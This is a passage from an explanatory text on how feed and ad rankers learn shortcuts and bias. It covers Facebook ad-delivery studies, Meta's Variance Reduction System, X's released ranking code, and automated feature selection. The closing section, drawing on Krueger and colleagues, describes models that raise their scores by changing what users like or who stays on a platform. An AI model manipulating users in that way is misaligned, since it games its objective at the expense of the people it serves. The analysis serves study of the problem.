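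For example, suppose that a model predicts comments from two yes-or-no inputs, whether the author is a close friend ($f$) and whether the post appeared in a small group ($g$). In the log the two always coincide. The comment rate is 5% when both are true and 1% when neither is. The model

$$p = 0.01 + a f + b g$$

fits the log equally well for any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 0.04. If $a$ is 0.04 and $b$ is zero, a stranger's post in a small group gets a prediction of 1%. If the values are the other way round, it gets 5%. Nothing in the log favours either model, so the result depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers the model started from.

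D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in deep-learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained the same system repeatedly, changing only details such as the random starting point, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In every application, models with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on these tests. Retraining won't fix the ink problem, because any model that predicts as well as possible from marked photographs has to use the ink. But when a procedure is underspecified, a better model with the same score may exist, and engineers may be able to find it.

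The study did not include a feed ranker, but rankers are deep networks with many correlated inputs, and platforms retrain them often. It is plausible, though unproven, that a ranker sometimes switches shortcuts while its overall calibration stays the same. Engineers can catch some of these changes by checking a model separately on different groups of users or posts, or by changing one thing about an input and seeing whether the output changes. Outsiders can run a version of the second test on a live platform, and several have done so with advertisements.

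### Position, popularity and length

People look at the top of a feed more than at anything further down, so a post in first place collects clicks that it would not have got in tenth. A common way to model this is

$$P(\text{click on post } i \text{ in slot } k) = e_k \, a_i$$

where $e_k$ is the chance that the user looks at slot $k$ and $a_i$ is the chance of a click once the user has looked. Suppose that everyone looks at slot 1 and 30% of people look at slot 10. Post A, with an appeal of 4%, sits in slot 1 and draws clicks on 4% of its impressions. Post B, with an appeal of 6%, sits in slot 10 and draws clicks on only 1.8%. A model trained on these clicks will rate A above B. The next ranking will put A on top again, and the new log will seem to confirm the choice.

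One standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by $e_k$. Post B's rate becomes 1.8% divided by 0.3, which is 6%. Engineers can estimate $e_k$ by randomly swapping posts between slots for a small share of users. Clicks from slots that hardly anyone looks at get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy, so engineers often cap the weights. Another correction gives the model each post's slot number as an input during training, then the same slot number for every post when it ranks. Meta's system cards list a post's position in the feed among the inputs, as this method requires. The method doesn't fully separate the effect of position from a post's appeal if the earlier ranker put the most appealing posts on top, because the slot number then also reflects appeal.

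Popularity can produce a similar loop. A post with 5,000 likes from 200,000 impressions has a like rate of 2.5%, while a post with 40 likes from 800 impressions has a rate of 5%. A model that uses raw like counts may still rank the first post higher, because posts with many likes have usually gone on to get more. Dividing likes by impressions removes the advantage of having been shown more often, and reserving some impressions for new posts provides data on how users respond to them. Neither step settles how much influence popularity should have. Some posts are popular because they are good, so ignoring popularity entirely would discard useful evidence.

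A model trained to predict viewing time can use a video's length as a shortcut. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute has still watched for 60 seconds, three times as long as someone who finishes a 20-second clip. The model will tend to score long, mediocre videos above short ones that people love. Predicting the share of the video watched reverses the bias, since short clips are easier to finish. Engineers can instead group videos by length and predict how a person's viewing time ranks within the group. One minute of a ten-minute video might then rank in the bottom fifth, and a complete viewing of the short clip near the top. LinkedIn makes a similar but rougher adjustment by varying the threshold for its "long dwell" target with the type of post.

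Video length is a borderline case between a shortcut and a wrong target. The model predicts watch time correctly, and its reliance on length is a fault only because the designers wanted watch time to indicate interest.

### Who sees a job ad

Advertisements appear in the same feed as posts, and machine-learned predictions help determine who sees them. The advertiser chooses an eligible audience. Whenever there is room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads that could go to that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

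$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. An ad with a high estimate can win the auction with a lower bid.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether this process could skew the audience of an ad whose targeting was neutral. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people reached, but not their race, so the researchers used location to estimate it. From North Carolina voter records, which state race, they uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's breakdown by location to estimate the breakdown by race. They ran each housing ad test twice, the second time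 with the regions reversed, so that a regional difference in taste would not be mistaken for a racial one.

Raising the daily budget from $1 to $50 changed the audience of an otherwise identical ad from over 55% men to under 45%. Lambrecht and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation, after their ads for science and engineering education went mostly to men even though women clicked on them more often. Women may be more expensive to reach because they click more, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them. This skew comes from the market, not from a shortcut. Ali and colleagues removed it from their other experiments by giving the ads in each comparison the same budget.

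With equal budgets, an ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, and an ad for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% women. The picture had the largest effect on who saw the ad. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

That made it unlikely that the system was just responding to clicks on these two ads. To check, the researchers ran ads with pictures they had made 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for invisible pictures that stereotypically appeal to men, and about 45% men for those that stereotypically appeal to women. The visible versions gave nearly the same results. This is strong evidence that software classified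 each image and used the result to estimate its relevance, though outsiders could not inspect the classifier.

The system probably estimates clicks on a new ad from clicks on earlier ads that resemble it. If men clicked more often on earlier ads with similar pictures, men get higher estimates for the new one. A woman who would have wanted to see it may get a low estimate because other women clicked less often on similar ads. A learned link between pixels and predicted clicks is enough to cause this, even when people can't see the picture, and the system needs neither a plan to exclude her nor an internal goal of reaching men. Goal misgeneralisation would also require the model to pursue the wrong goal skilfully under new conditions.

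Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same audience and budget, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers.

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women (most extreme result) |
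| Taxi driver | 75% Black (most extreme result) |

Audiences for the housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black. The researchers also ran a plain ad linking to Google for comparison, and its audience was close to the higher figure. The skew therefore came mainly from housing ads that reached fewer Black users than the plain ad did.

They also advertised lists of hip-hop and country albums, which reached audiences that were 13% and 80% white, respectively. Ali and colleagues accept that the system could be showing people relevant ads, as intended, if tastes really differ. Delivering job and housing ads the same way may break anti-discrimination law. So whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what the people responsible for the system want it to do, or what the law requires. The predictions could even be correct on average. If men click more on ads for lumber work, a model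 can reduce its loss by showing the ads to men, and women who want the work will still miss them.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

Facebook's first remedies, adopted to settle several lawsuits, stopped advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. Imana and colleagues describe a later audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues of Special Ad Audiences, a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to those they had already chosen. The audit found that demographic bias persisted, so removing the obvious inputs had not removed the patterns associated with them.

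In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and to build a new system to reduce disparities. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department says was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

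The new Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares two sets of proportions. A group's eligible ratio, $E_g$, is its share of all the ad impressions that people in the ad's eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio, $D_g$, is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men make up 45% of eligible impressions but 65% of those delivered, and women make up 55% of eligible impressions but 35% of those delivered, the variance is 0.20. A fifth of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratio. As the ad runs, a machine-learned module raises or lowers Meta's bids for different users to bring the two ratios closer together.

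The module receives an embedding of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but not the individual's sex or race. To measure variance, Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly. It also follows that if an embedding contains enough information to correct a skew, it contains enough to produce one.

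The settlement's targets, agreed in January 2023, require 90.2% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 80.1% to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, the external reviewer that Meta pays and the Justice Department approves, calculated that 81.3% of these ads met the limit for race in one reporting period, the same figure as Meta's. But Guidehouse worked from aggregated data that Meta had supplied, so it could check Meta's arithmetic much better than the underlying measurements.

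In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system on real ads. They ran each ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad to turn VRS on. The ads were for other things, including hair products, golf and universities, because mislabelling a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was already under 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

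These results need some caution because the researchers could not see the eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of their own VRS ads. This method assumes that VRS works, and it makes those ads look closer to the target. The raw shares do not depend on that assumption. A hair-product ad that stereotypically appeals to Black women reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without VRS, and 43% to 44% Black when it was labelled as a housing ad.

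On average, the VRS correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. The settlement allows this because its measure counts impressions instead of people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, and the measured variance is zero. They also tested splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than VRS did.

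Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where no legal target applied, but it had much less effect there. With either label, the hair-product ad's audience was still 55% to 60% Black, and its variance stayed above 10%.

### Rulings outside the settlement

The campaign group Global Witness has pointed out that the settlement covers only housing ads shown to users in the United States. It ran its own test in Britain with real job ads and let Facebook choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Without controls like those of Ali and colleagues, the test cannot show how much of the skew came from predicted clicks and how much from the price of reaching each group.

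Global Witness and women's organisations took similar findings to regulators in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, CNN). The French Defender of Rights found indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected that decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

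Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants, said that Meta had accepted at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location (interview in Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, October 2026). If so, the system could produce the skew directly from gender as well as through any indirect signals. The institute did not find age discrimination, and Meta disputed throughout that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over it.

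The US Justice Department had secured court oversight of the housing settlement through 27 June 2026, which has now passed. In a separate case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. A court in Washington, D.C. refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the plaintiff. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

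### LinkedIn and the profile tests

In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn changed their listed gender to male to test whether more people would see their posts. Some also changed their names, including a product strategist called Michelle in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025). The women used the hashtag #WearthePants. Heavy users had already been complaining for months about falling reach.

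Several users reported large effects. One told Sifted that her impressions rose by 421% within days. When a female reporter at AFP switched her settings to male, her posts gained thousands more impressions than the week before. In another test, two women and two men published the same post at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers combined and the men had about 9,400, but the men's posts did much better, according to The Independent.

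LinkedIn's spokesperson told Sifted that "our algorithms do not use gender as a ranking signal" and that changing gender on a profile does not affect how posts appear. Even if this is accurate, a ranker could still learn a shortcut, such as favouring a writing style more common among men, much as Facebook's ad system could use a picture. Megan Cornish, whose post views rose by 399% in a week, had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more assertive language, so the rise could reflect the gender setting, the wording or neither.

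Chance could also produce many of these results, because reach varies greatly from one post to the next. Suppose 1,000 women change their settings, and one in 20 would have seen her reach triple that week anyway. Those 50 women will have a striking result to share, while the other 950 have less reason to post. People are also more likely to try the test after a bad week, when their numbers would probably have recovered without it. The comparison between two women and two men avoids the problem of different weeks, but it involves only four people, each with different followers.

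Readers may have caused part of any real difference. If LinkedIn members click more on posts by people they take to be men, a ranker trained on clicks will learn to favour those posts, even if its inputs don't include a gender field. Separating these causes would require randomly assigning many users to change only the gender field, only the wording, or nothing, while all of them kept posting comparable material.

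## Features that a model builds or selects for itself

A ranker can favour one group of authors without having a field for that group, because modern models make many of their own inputs. Engineers once had to define and compute a quantity such as how much a person likes videos late at night before a model could use it as an input. Platforms have since left more of this work to training. The earliest automated methods combined inputs that engineers supplied, later ones also discarded some of those inputs, and the newest models work from a nearly raw record of what each person did.

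### Trees, embeddings and crosses

An early example comes from Facebook's advertising. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), He, Pan and colleagues fed the output of decision trees into a second, simpler model. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions. For example, a tree might split impressions by whether the viewer has clicked on the advertiser before, then split those with an earlier click by whether it is after midnight. This tree has three end points, or leaves: viewers with no earlier click, viewers with an earlier click who see the ad by day, and viewers with an earlier click who see it after midnight. The training software chooses each split because it lowers the loss, so engineers don't have to specify the combination of earlier clicks and late hours.

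The system then records which leaf of each tree an impression reached. If an impression lands in the last leaf of the three-leaf tree and the first leaf of another tree with two leaves, the record is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). A logistic regression uses this record in place of the original data, adding up a learned weight for each entry and turning the sum into a probability. The trees and the regression together predicted clicks over 3% better than either did alone. He and colleagues also measured how much each original input contributed to the trees. The top ten inputs accounted for about half of the total, and the last 300 for less than 1%, so a full list of the inputs would have given a poor idea of what drove the predictions.

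An embedding is harder to interpret than a leaf of a decision tree, which a person can read as a chain of questions. Each author starts at a random point in the embedding space, and gradient descent moves that point in whatever direction reduces the loss. Authors whose posts draw similar responses from similar people end up near each other. Nobody assigns meanings to the directions in this space, and a direction may correspond to sport, a language, popularity after midnight, or a mixture of these.

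Many useful patterns involve combinations of inputs, which engineers call feature crosses. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, too many for people to try by hand. Google's *DCN V2* (Wang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with layers that build the crosses:

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

Here $x_0$ is the list of original inputs, $x_l$ is the list after $l$ layers, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose that $n$ is 1 late at night, $v$ is 1 for a video, and both are otherwise 0. If training has set the weight linking $v$ to $n$ to 2 and the other learned numbers are zero, the first layer turns the entry $n$ into $n + 2nv$. That is 0 by day, 1 for a late-night text post and 3 for a late-night video. Another layer could add a third condition, such as whether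 the author is a stranger. Engineers choose the number of layers, which limits how many inputs can combine, and the data determine which combinations get large weights.

### Gates that keep or drop inputs

Every input costs storage and time, so engineers want to drop those that add little. They can automate the choice by attaching a gate to each input, a trainable number that multiplies it. A gate of 1 keeps the input and a gate of 0 removes it. In its simplest form, the procedure looks for

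$$\min_{\theta,\,g}\; L(\theta, g) + \lambda \sum_j g_j$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $\theta$ stands for all the model's other adjustable numbers, $g_j$ is the gate on feature $j$, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one feature. Gradient descent needs to move in small steps, so practical methods let the gates take values between 0 and 1 during the search and force a decision afterwards.

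*AutoFIS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) puts gates on crosses. Its optimiser sets the weak gates to exactly zero, and engineers then retrain the model with the remaining crosses. In a ten-day test on Huawei's app store, the method raised the click rate by 20.3% over the previous model. *AutoField* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts gates on whole fields, such as a user's city or device. It trains the network on one part of the data and the gates on another, so that the gates favour inputs that help on data the network was not fitted to. It keeps a set number of fields instead of penalising each one.

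Later methods make finer choices. *AdaFS* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) can weight the same field differently from one impression to the next, and *Optimizing Feature Set for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes gates on individual values, so a model might keep one city and drop another. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on public records of ad clicks, and evidence from an app store may not apply to social feeds, so it is unclear how much the large feeds rely on them.

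In an invented example of what can go wrong, a team is training a sub-model to predict comments and has two candidate features. *Topic match* measures how well a post's subject fits what the viewer usually reads. *Late-night use* is the share of the post's views so far that came after midnight. The sub-model incurs a penalty of 0.002 for each feature it keeps.

| Features kept | Reduction in loss | Cost | Net gain |
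|---|---|---|---|
| Topic match | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Late-night use | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The procedure keeps only late-night use. Topic match is nearly as good by itself, but the two features overlap, so adding it to late-night use reduces the loss by just 0.001, half the penalty for including it. Someone who opens the app at breakfast now gets posts that did well after midnight, whatever their subject. The team chose the target and a penalty that represented the computation a feature requires, but nobody decided that late-night use should drive the feed.

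The procedure keeps only late-night use at any penalty per feature from 0.001 up to 0.012, and keeps both features only if the penalty is below 0.001. The result is much more sensitive to the data than to the penalty. If the reductions for the single features were swapped in another month's log, the procedure would keep only topic match and report the same net gain. The team's dashboard would then show no difference between the two models, even though they rank posts by quite different things.

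Engineers can intervene if they notice that the procedure has dropped topic match. Suppose they want the feed to reflect people's interests, so they remove the penalty for including that feature. The net gain is then 0.010 for either feature alone and 0.011 for both, so the procedure keeps both. But the engineers have to know that topic match deserves protection, and automatic selection was supposed to spare them that kind of judgement.

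### Models that read the raw history

Gates select from features that people have defined. Sequence models remove much of the need to define features by taking in a person's past actions in order, as a language model takes in words. LinkedIn's Feed SR, which uses a year of logged impressions, is one such model.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes HSTU (hierarchical sequential transduction units), the design of a large early system from Meta. It represents a person as a long list of posts and the actions they took on them. An attention layer compares a candidate post with the events in the list, weights each event by its relevance, and adds up the events' embeddings using those weights. For example, when the system scores Saanvi's new running video for Juan, the running videos he liked last month may get large weights and the football clips he skipped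 may get small ones.

In standard attention the weights add up to one, so 50 liked cooking videos can look much like five. HSTU does not have this constraint, which preserves information about quantity. That matters because many hand-made features are counts, such as Meta's seven-day count of quick scrolls past the same friend. A sequence model can work out something similar from the raw events. It could also count over nine days, or count only what happened at night. The result would be a pattern of numbers inside the network, without a name or an entry in any list of inputs.

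Zhai and colleagues reported a 12.4% gain in online tests from a version of their new model with 1.5 trillion parameters. When they limited the older ranking model to the inputs the new one used, its predictions became much worse. This suggests that the new model was reconstructing much of what the engineered features had provided.

The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan built a ranker on a similar design but kept its hand-made crosses, because dropping them significantly hurt performance. *MTGR* (Han, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the model larger did not compensate for the loss. Food delivery depends heavily on time and place, which may partly explain why Meituan still needed engineered features when others did not.

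The *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates recommendations directly for the short-video platform Kuaishou, replacing the separate stages of retrieval and ranking. The model handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main apps. A neural network also learns how to combine several predicted actions into one preference score for each user, in place of the hand-set weights in a value formula. Engineers still choose which recorded actions that network trains on.

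### X's ranking system in 2026

X is the best public case because it has released code for a sequence-based feed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish within seven days all the code that determines which posts and ads people get, and to make further releases monthly. The code appeared on 20 January, and X expanded it on 15 May and 13 August. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November.

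When a user opens the For You feed, a component called Thunder collects recent posts from the accounts they follow. Phoenix, the machine-learned part, searches the rest of the platform. Like Instagram's Explore, it retrieves the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. The system then filters out posts such as duplicates, those the user has already seen and those from blocked accounts, and ranks the rest.

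The ranker is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. X calls it "Grok-based" because the company adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model released by its sister company xAI. According to *x-algo* (2026), an outside analysis of the May code, the ranker works from scrambled ID numbers for the post, its author and the viewer, and does not use the post's text. A separate service, Grox, which X added to the release in May, classifies content for purposes such as catching spam.

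The system uses a method called hashing to find embeddings for these ID numbers. X has too many posts to store a separate embedding for each, so a formula assigns each ID to a row in a smaller table, where unrelated posts may share a row. The system uses several formulas and combines the rows. With a million rows, two given posts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a row under one formula, and about a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing rows under both of two independent formulas. Training has not yet adjusted a new post's rows to fit it, so the ranker probably has to rely more on what it has learned about the author.

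The ranker's information about the viewer is mainly a history of the posts they have engaged with. The January version of Phoenix used the last 128 of these posts, according to Social Media Today. The ranker uses this history and the candidate post to estimate the chance that the viewer will take each action. helloai counted 19 predicted actions in the May code in *x just open sourced its algorithm*, while X's documentation lists 15.

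X also adopted a rule called candidate isolation. In an ordinary transformer, every item in the list can affect the calculation for every other item. X blocks this between candidate posts, so a post's score depends on the viewer's history and the post itself, not on the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse, but it also prevents the ranker from taking repetition into account. If five accounts post nearly the same joke, each copy gets the score it would have got alone, and all five may rank at the top unless something outside the ranker spreads them out.

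The August release included the weights that turn predictions into a score. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a private message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing it in the ordinary way | 2 |
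| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights, like Twitter's in 2023, multiply probabilities. Some readers missed this and concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. X's engineers pointed out the next day that a report is, on average, over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, that chance adds 0.02 to the post's score. A report a thousand times less likely would subtract about 0.009. A 0.1% chance that the viewer copies the link also adds 0.02.

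### "Every single hand-engineered feature"

In its documentation for the January release, X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (fixed rules of thumb) from the system. The sentence was still there in May. Further down the May page, X makes the narrower claim that it does no manual feature engineering "for content relevance".

The narrow version is roughly accurate for the ranker. In 2023, Twitter's system had hundreds of engineered features, and helloai found in the May code "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it." People still prepare some of the input by hand. helloai found that the model receives a post's age in 60-minute steps, so someone decided that posts 59 and 61 minutes old should count as different ages.

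The claim is wrong for the system as a whole. Antipov describes fixed rules in the August code. The system removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking. It multiplies the score of any post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, so a post from such an account that scores 0.12 drops to 0.09 and ranks below a followed account's post at 0.10. Each further post by the same author gets a smaller multiplier, with a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. A component called VMRanker then rearranges posts so that adjacent posts are less alike, which lowers predicted engagement somewhat.

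The code also boosts new authors by lifting some of their posts towards roughly the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The boost applies to posts that are less than a day old and have few impressions, from accounts with up to 1,000 followers. Some of the settings differ between experimental groups. X's engineers wrote this rule to compensate for a model that relies on past engagement and so has little data on newcomers. Similarly, they wrote the rules on repeated authors and similar neighbours because candidate isolation leaves the ranker unable to deal with repetition.

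Parts of the older system survive too. helloai described SimClusters, which groups accounts into communities, as part of the 2023 "sprawl" that the transformer had replaced. But according to Antipov, SimClusters works alongside Phoenix in the August code to find posts from strangers. The languages in the repository also suggest that older code survives. The May release was entirely in Rust and Python, but Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that about 24% of the August release was in Scala, the language of much of the 2023 code. X had probably left the old components out of the earlier releases rather than brought them back.

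The weights are the most important hand-made part, but X's engineers also decided which behaviour counts. Antipov reports that a block, mute or report affects ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. This heuristic is a sensible defence against organised campaigns. If a group shares a link to a post in a chat and its members all report the post, those reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports from the home feed.

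### The missing friends

In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a change to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports his explanation that data on mutuals "was missing from the algo", so friends appeared less often in replies, which felt "more like a battleground". Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought the fix should not have been necessary.

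If the transformer could learn everything relevant from engagement histories, it should have learned that people care about replies from friends. It may have learned this only weakly, because 128 recent actions might include few that involved friends, or because a reply to a stranger counts as much as a reply to a friend. X solved the problem with the older method of having an engineer add, by hand, a feature that someone thought important.

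X's May documentation had already listed mutual-follow graphs and mutual-follow scores among the data that the system attaches to viewers and posts. Both accounts could be true if the system fetched the data without using it to rank, or used it somewhere else. But anyone who read the list in May would reasonably have concluded that mutual follows already influenced the feed.

Some informal evidence suggests that the fix worked. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi had an AI model count the first 300 items in his feed. Accounts he followed supplied 37% of them, up from 27% in an earlier count. These counts cover one user on two occasions, without a comparison group, and other changes to the feed could have contributed to the increase.

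### What X has not published

The January code revealed little about how the live feed behaves, and researchers told Engadget that it did not offer useful transparency. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the code less transparent than it looked. He said that earlier versions had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and separate measurements for Republican and Democratic posts. A transformer could favour an author just as strongly through its learned parameters, without the author's name appearing in the code.

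ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claims that its August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and that outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix before publication. The release includes the training code and synthetic data to try it on, so researchers can check that the code works and study what the architecture is able to learn. But learned features also depend on the data, so a Phoenix trained on synthetic users would build features that suit those users. The small pre-trained model that X supplied in May has the same limitation to a lesser degree, because with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers it may represent people and posts quite differently from the live model.

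*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide, lists what the August release leaves out, including the live model's trained weights, the instructions given to Grox, the ads auction and the way the system builds each user's action history. Several cutoffs for how severe a violation must be appear only as 9.99, a placeholder. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk had promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the running system matches it.

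For learned features, the most serious omission is the trained weights, which contain the features themselves. The missing code for the action history matters nearly as much. Feature engineering for older rankers meant defining hundreds of inputs, but for a sequence model much of it consists of deciding which events enter the history, how far back it goes and what information comes with each event. If the history includes the time of every action, the model can build its own measure of late-night use. If it includes posts that a person scrolled past as well as those they engaged with, the model can learn what bores them. X made these choices by hand, and outsiders can't see how.

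### Inputs and objectives

Choosing which features to use is different from choosing an objective. When the gates in the example removed topic match, the model was still trained to predict comments with the same loss formula, and the weight on comments in the value formula did not change. The trained model does not have to represent late-night posts as a goal. If late-night use stopped predicting comments, the next round of training would probably drop that feature, since it had been kept only because of its effect on the loss.

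In October 2026, people at X, rather than a model, changed what the feed's system predicts and looks for. Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people view posts and a retrieval model that finds posts they are likely to read to the end, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports. How much these changes will alter the feed is unclear, because X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have relative to its existing signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

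However, feature selection determines which shortcuts are available. A sub-model without access to pictures cannot rely on a newspaper's blue banner. If late-night use is the only feature left, the sub-model has to rely on it, even for viewers whose interests are obvious from what they read. The gates do not prevent shortcuts, because they are learned from the same kind of log and with the same loss as the rest of the model. Suppose the platform adds an 11 p.m. reminder that persuades many people to close the app. Late-night views become rare, and the feature loses most of its predictive value. The model cannot use topic match, which would have kept working, because feature selection removed it.

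A list of inputs can therefore mislead by including things that hardly affect the ranking, as with the last 300 inputs in Facebook's ad model, or by leaving out something the model uses all the time. A team that deleted late-night use from a sequence model's inputs could find that the model had rebuilt it from the times of past actions. Even without those times, the embeddings could carry the same information if authors who are popular after midnight end up close together. The team could then truthfully state that late-night use was not an input, while the feed went on promoting the same posts. To find out whether the model still used it, the team would have to examine the trained network, or change people's late-night histories and measure whether the ranking changed.

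## When a model can score better by changing its users

A feed's sub-models learn only from posts that the feed has shown. Suppose Juan would click on 7% of gardening posts and 5% of football posts, but a model starts with estimates of 4% and 5%. If the feed always shows the topic with the higher estimate, Juan sees only football and clicks on 5% of it, which confirms the football estimate. He never sees a gardening post, so the model never corrects its 4% estimate. The usual remedy, called exploration, is to reserve a few places for posts the ranker would not have chosen, although this loses some clicks.

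According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, on Kuaishou's generative recommender, a model trained only on videos that an older system chose to show will imitate that system and cannot do much better. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test of how much the source of the training data matters, using two versions trained on about the same number of examples. The version that learned only from videos the older system had shown drew 5.0% fewer comments on the main app than the first OneRec. The version that also learned from videos OneRec itself had shown drew 6.4% more.

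This loop can operate even if Juan's tastes never change. What the feed shows him may also change what he likes or whether he opens the app, and some of those changes would make a model's predictions more accurate.

### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this kind of change. The shift can be in what particular users like or in who uses the platform. If a feed full of angry political posts drives moderate users away, the model may become more accurate because the remaining users are easier to predict, even though nobody's opinions have changed. Such shifts can also be good. For example, a collision warning can prevent the crash it predicts by prompting the driver to brake.

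Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the model's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

There is an incentive to turn a casual football viewer into a predictable fan if the feed can do so. The incentive stays hidden if training accounts only for the loss on the current impression. A change in the training procedure could reveal it, even if the loss formula stays the same. Even then, the model might not learn to act on it, because the effect could be too small to detect among everything else that influences clicks.

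### A prediction test with a way to cheat

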